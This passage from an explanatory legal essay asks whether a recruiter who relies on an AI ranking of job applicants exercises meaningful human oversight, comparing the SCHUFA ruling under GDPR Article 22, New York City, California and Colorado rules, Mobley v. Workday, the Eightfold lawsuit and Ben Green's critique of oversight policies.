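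The CJEU concluded that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

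The result therefore depends on how people use a score. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal (MediaLaws, *The Schufa ruling*). The judgment gives no percentage above which reliance becomes strong.

The recruiter contacted nobody below tenth place, so she relied on the ranking at least as consistently as the banks relied on SCHUFA's scores. If she does this for every vacancy, the applicant in 11th place could argue that the rank was the decision. Article 22 would then prohibit that decision unless it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant could demand human intervention and contest the result.

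The employer could reply in two ways. First, SCHUFA was a separate company that sold scores to lenders, whereas a software supplier may process data only on the employer's instructions. In that case, there would be no gap in legal protection between two organisations, and the dispute would be about whether the employer's own rejection was solely automated. Second, in sourcing only, the employer could argue that someone who never applied and doesn't know about the vacancy may not be significantly affected by not being contacted.

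### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as by a person. Employers that use such a tool must commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

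The recruiter seems to have used only rank to separate the 290 from the ten. Her employer might answer that she read short summaries in the list, or that she would have continued if the first ten had been weak. The employer is also the first to judge whether the law covers its tool, so it has a reason to describe the score as one factor among many. And the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, which excludes most sourcing.

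Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day and that the state comptroller criticized the law's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

California has two relevant sets of rules. The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They still apply if the employer adds a human reviewer, however many files that person reads.

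The privacy regulations come much closer to a test of independent judgement. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter may meet the first and third conditions, but she looked at no other information about the 290. Businesses that already use such tools for hiring have until January 2027 to comply.

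Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring. The system's output has to assist the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. A ranking of 300 applicants plainly can alter the outcome. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, and proposals to rewrite it followed, so an employer needs to check the current wording before relying on this test.

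### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known American case, rejected applicants are suing the software company Workday instead of the employers. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He and the other plaintiffs claim that Workday's AI had a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged some groups, whether or not anyone intended it to. Workday denies this. It told The Spokesman-Review that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

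Judge Rita Lin has so far not accepted that answer as a reason to end the case. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cites her earlier ruling that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process", which she described as broader than automatic rejection. Even if Workday's software can't reject anyone by itself, an applicant with a "low" match label could have been denied a recommendation.

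For the age claim, the order defines that denial by three conditions: Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application; the result was not a recommendation to hire; and either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. How much weight each employer gave the result doesn't matter at this stage. The order leaves open which results count as a denial, for example whether anything below "strong" does.

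Workday would not be liable if its software only applied criteria the employer had chosen. Lin compared this to an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview those above a cut-off. The employer, not the maker of the spreadsheet, would be discriminating.

Lin applied a standard close to plausibility, and the order's only effect was to let people over 40 receive notice and join the case. None of this is a finding that Workday discriminated. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* therefore goes too far when it reports that she held Workday to be the employers' agent.

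In 2026, Lin ruled in the Workday case that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts had ruled the other way, according to HR Dive. In June, she let claims under California law proceed (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*), and in July she refused Workday an early appeal (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In September, the plaintiffs asked for class status (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*), which would extend the case to race, sex and disability claims by possibly millions of people.

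Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

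Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the descriptions could match even if the features changed how often older people were rejected. The plaintiffs still need evidence of that change, and Workday says their expert did not analyse age. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

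Employers can also defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions that show this.

### The case against Eightfold

Two applicants sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, in a California state court on 20 January 2026. They allege that it secretly compiled personal data about applicants and scored their likelihood of success from 0 to 5, and that employers often discarded low-ranked people before a human looked at their applications (*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, National Law Review, 2026). Eightfold denies the claims and says it uses data that candidates intentionally shared or that its customers provided.

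The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If so, applicants should have received disclosures and a chance to see and dispute the report before it counted against them. This claim doesn't depend on showing bias. The court had not decided whether the act covers such scores when the National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) discussed the case in February.

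On this theory, Eightfold would owe the same disclosures even if the recruiter had studied all 300 files. But a right to dispute the report could help the 290 applicants outside the top ten in a way that reading those ten more closely could not, because applicants are well placed to notice that the software has misread a job title.

### The recruiter under each test

Only some of these tests would distinguish the recruiter from a colleague who read every file. The last two rows describe legal theories that no court has accepted in a final ruling.

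| Test | What it depends on | The 290 unopened files |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Interface | Allowed, if she could easily have opened them |
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Presence of a person | Outside the ban, because she took part |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Behaviour | Rank may itself be the decision |
| New York City | Behaviour (weight given to the output) | Probably covered, if they applied |
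| California privacy rules | Behaviour, knowledge and authority | Probably too little human involvement |
| California civil rights rules | Whether the tool helps with the decision | Covered, whatever she read |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Whether the output could alter the decision | Covered, whatever she read |
| Mobley | The software's part in the decision | Possibly denied a recommendation |
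| Eightfold | Whether the score is a consumer report | Same duties, whatever she read |

The behavioural tests still can't establish independence. A recruiter who opens all 300 files for three seconds each and then contacts the top ten would do better on most of them, but she might have judged no more independently.

### Whether oversight rules can work

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and criticised the whole approach. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies do harm, because having a human involved makes faulty software seem acceptable and shifts the blame from the institution that bought it to the person using it.

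Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. Private employers don't answer to voters, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that regulators don't need to know what the recruiter was thinking. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. It also requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and normally to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An inspector can ask for the training records, count the clicks it takes to override a ranking and, if the logs are detailed enough, see that the recruiter never opened 290 files. An employer that gave her no training, or no authority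 to depart from the list, could be in breach.

This answers the objection that oversight duties are too vague to enforce, but not Green's main point. Even if an employer trains its recruiters, keeps perfect logs and buys a well-designed tool, the recruiters might still miss most of the tool's mistakes. A regulator could check this by requiring employers to add invented applicants with the wrong rank and report how many their recruiters caught. None of the rules above explicitly requires such a test.
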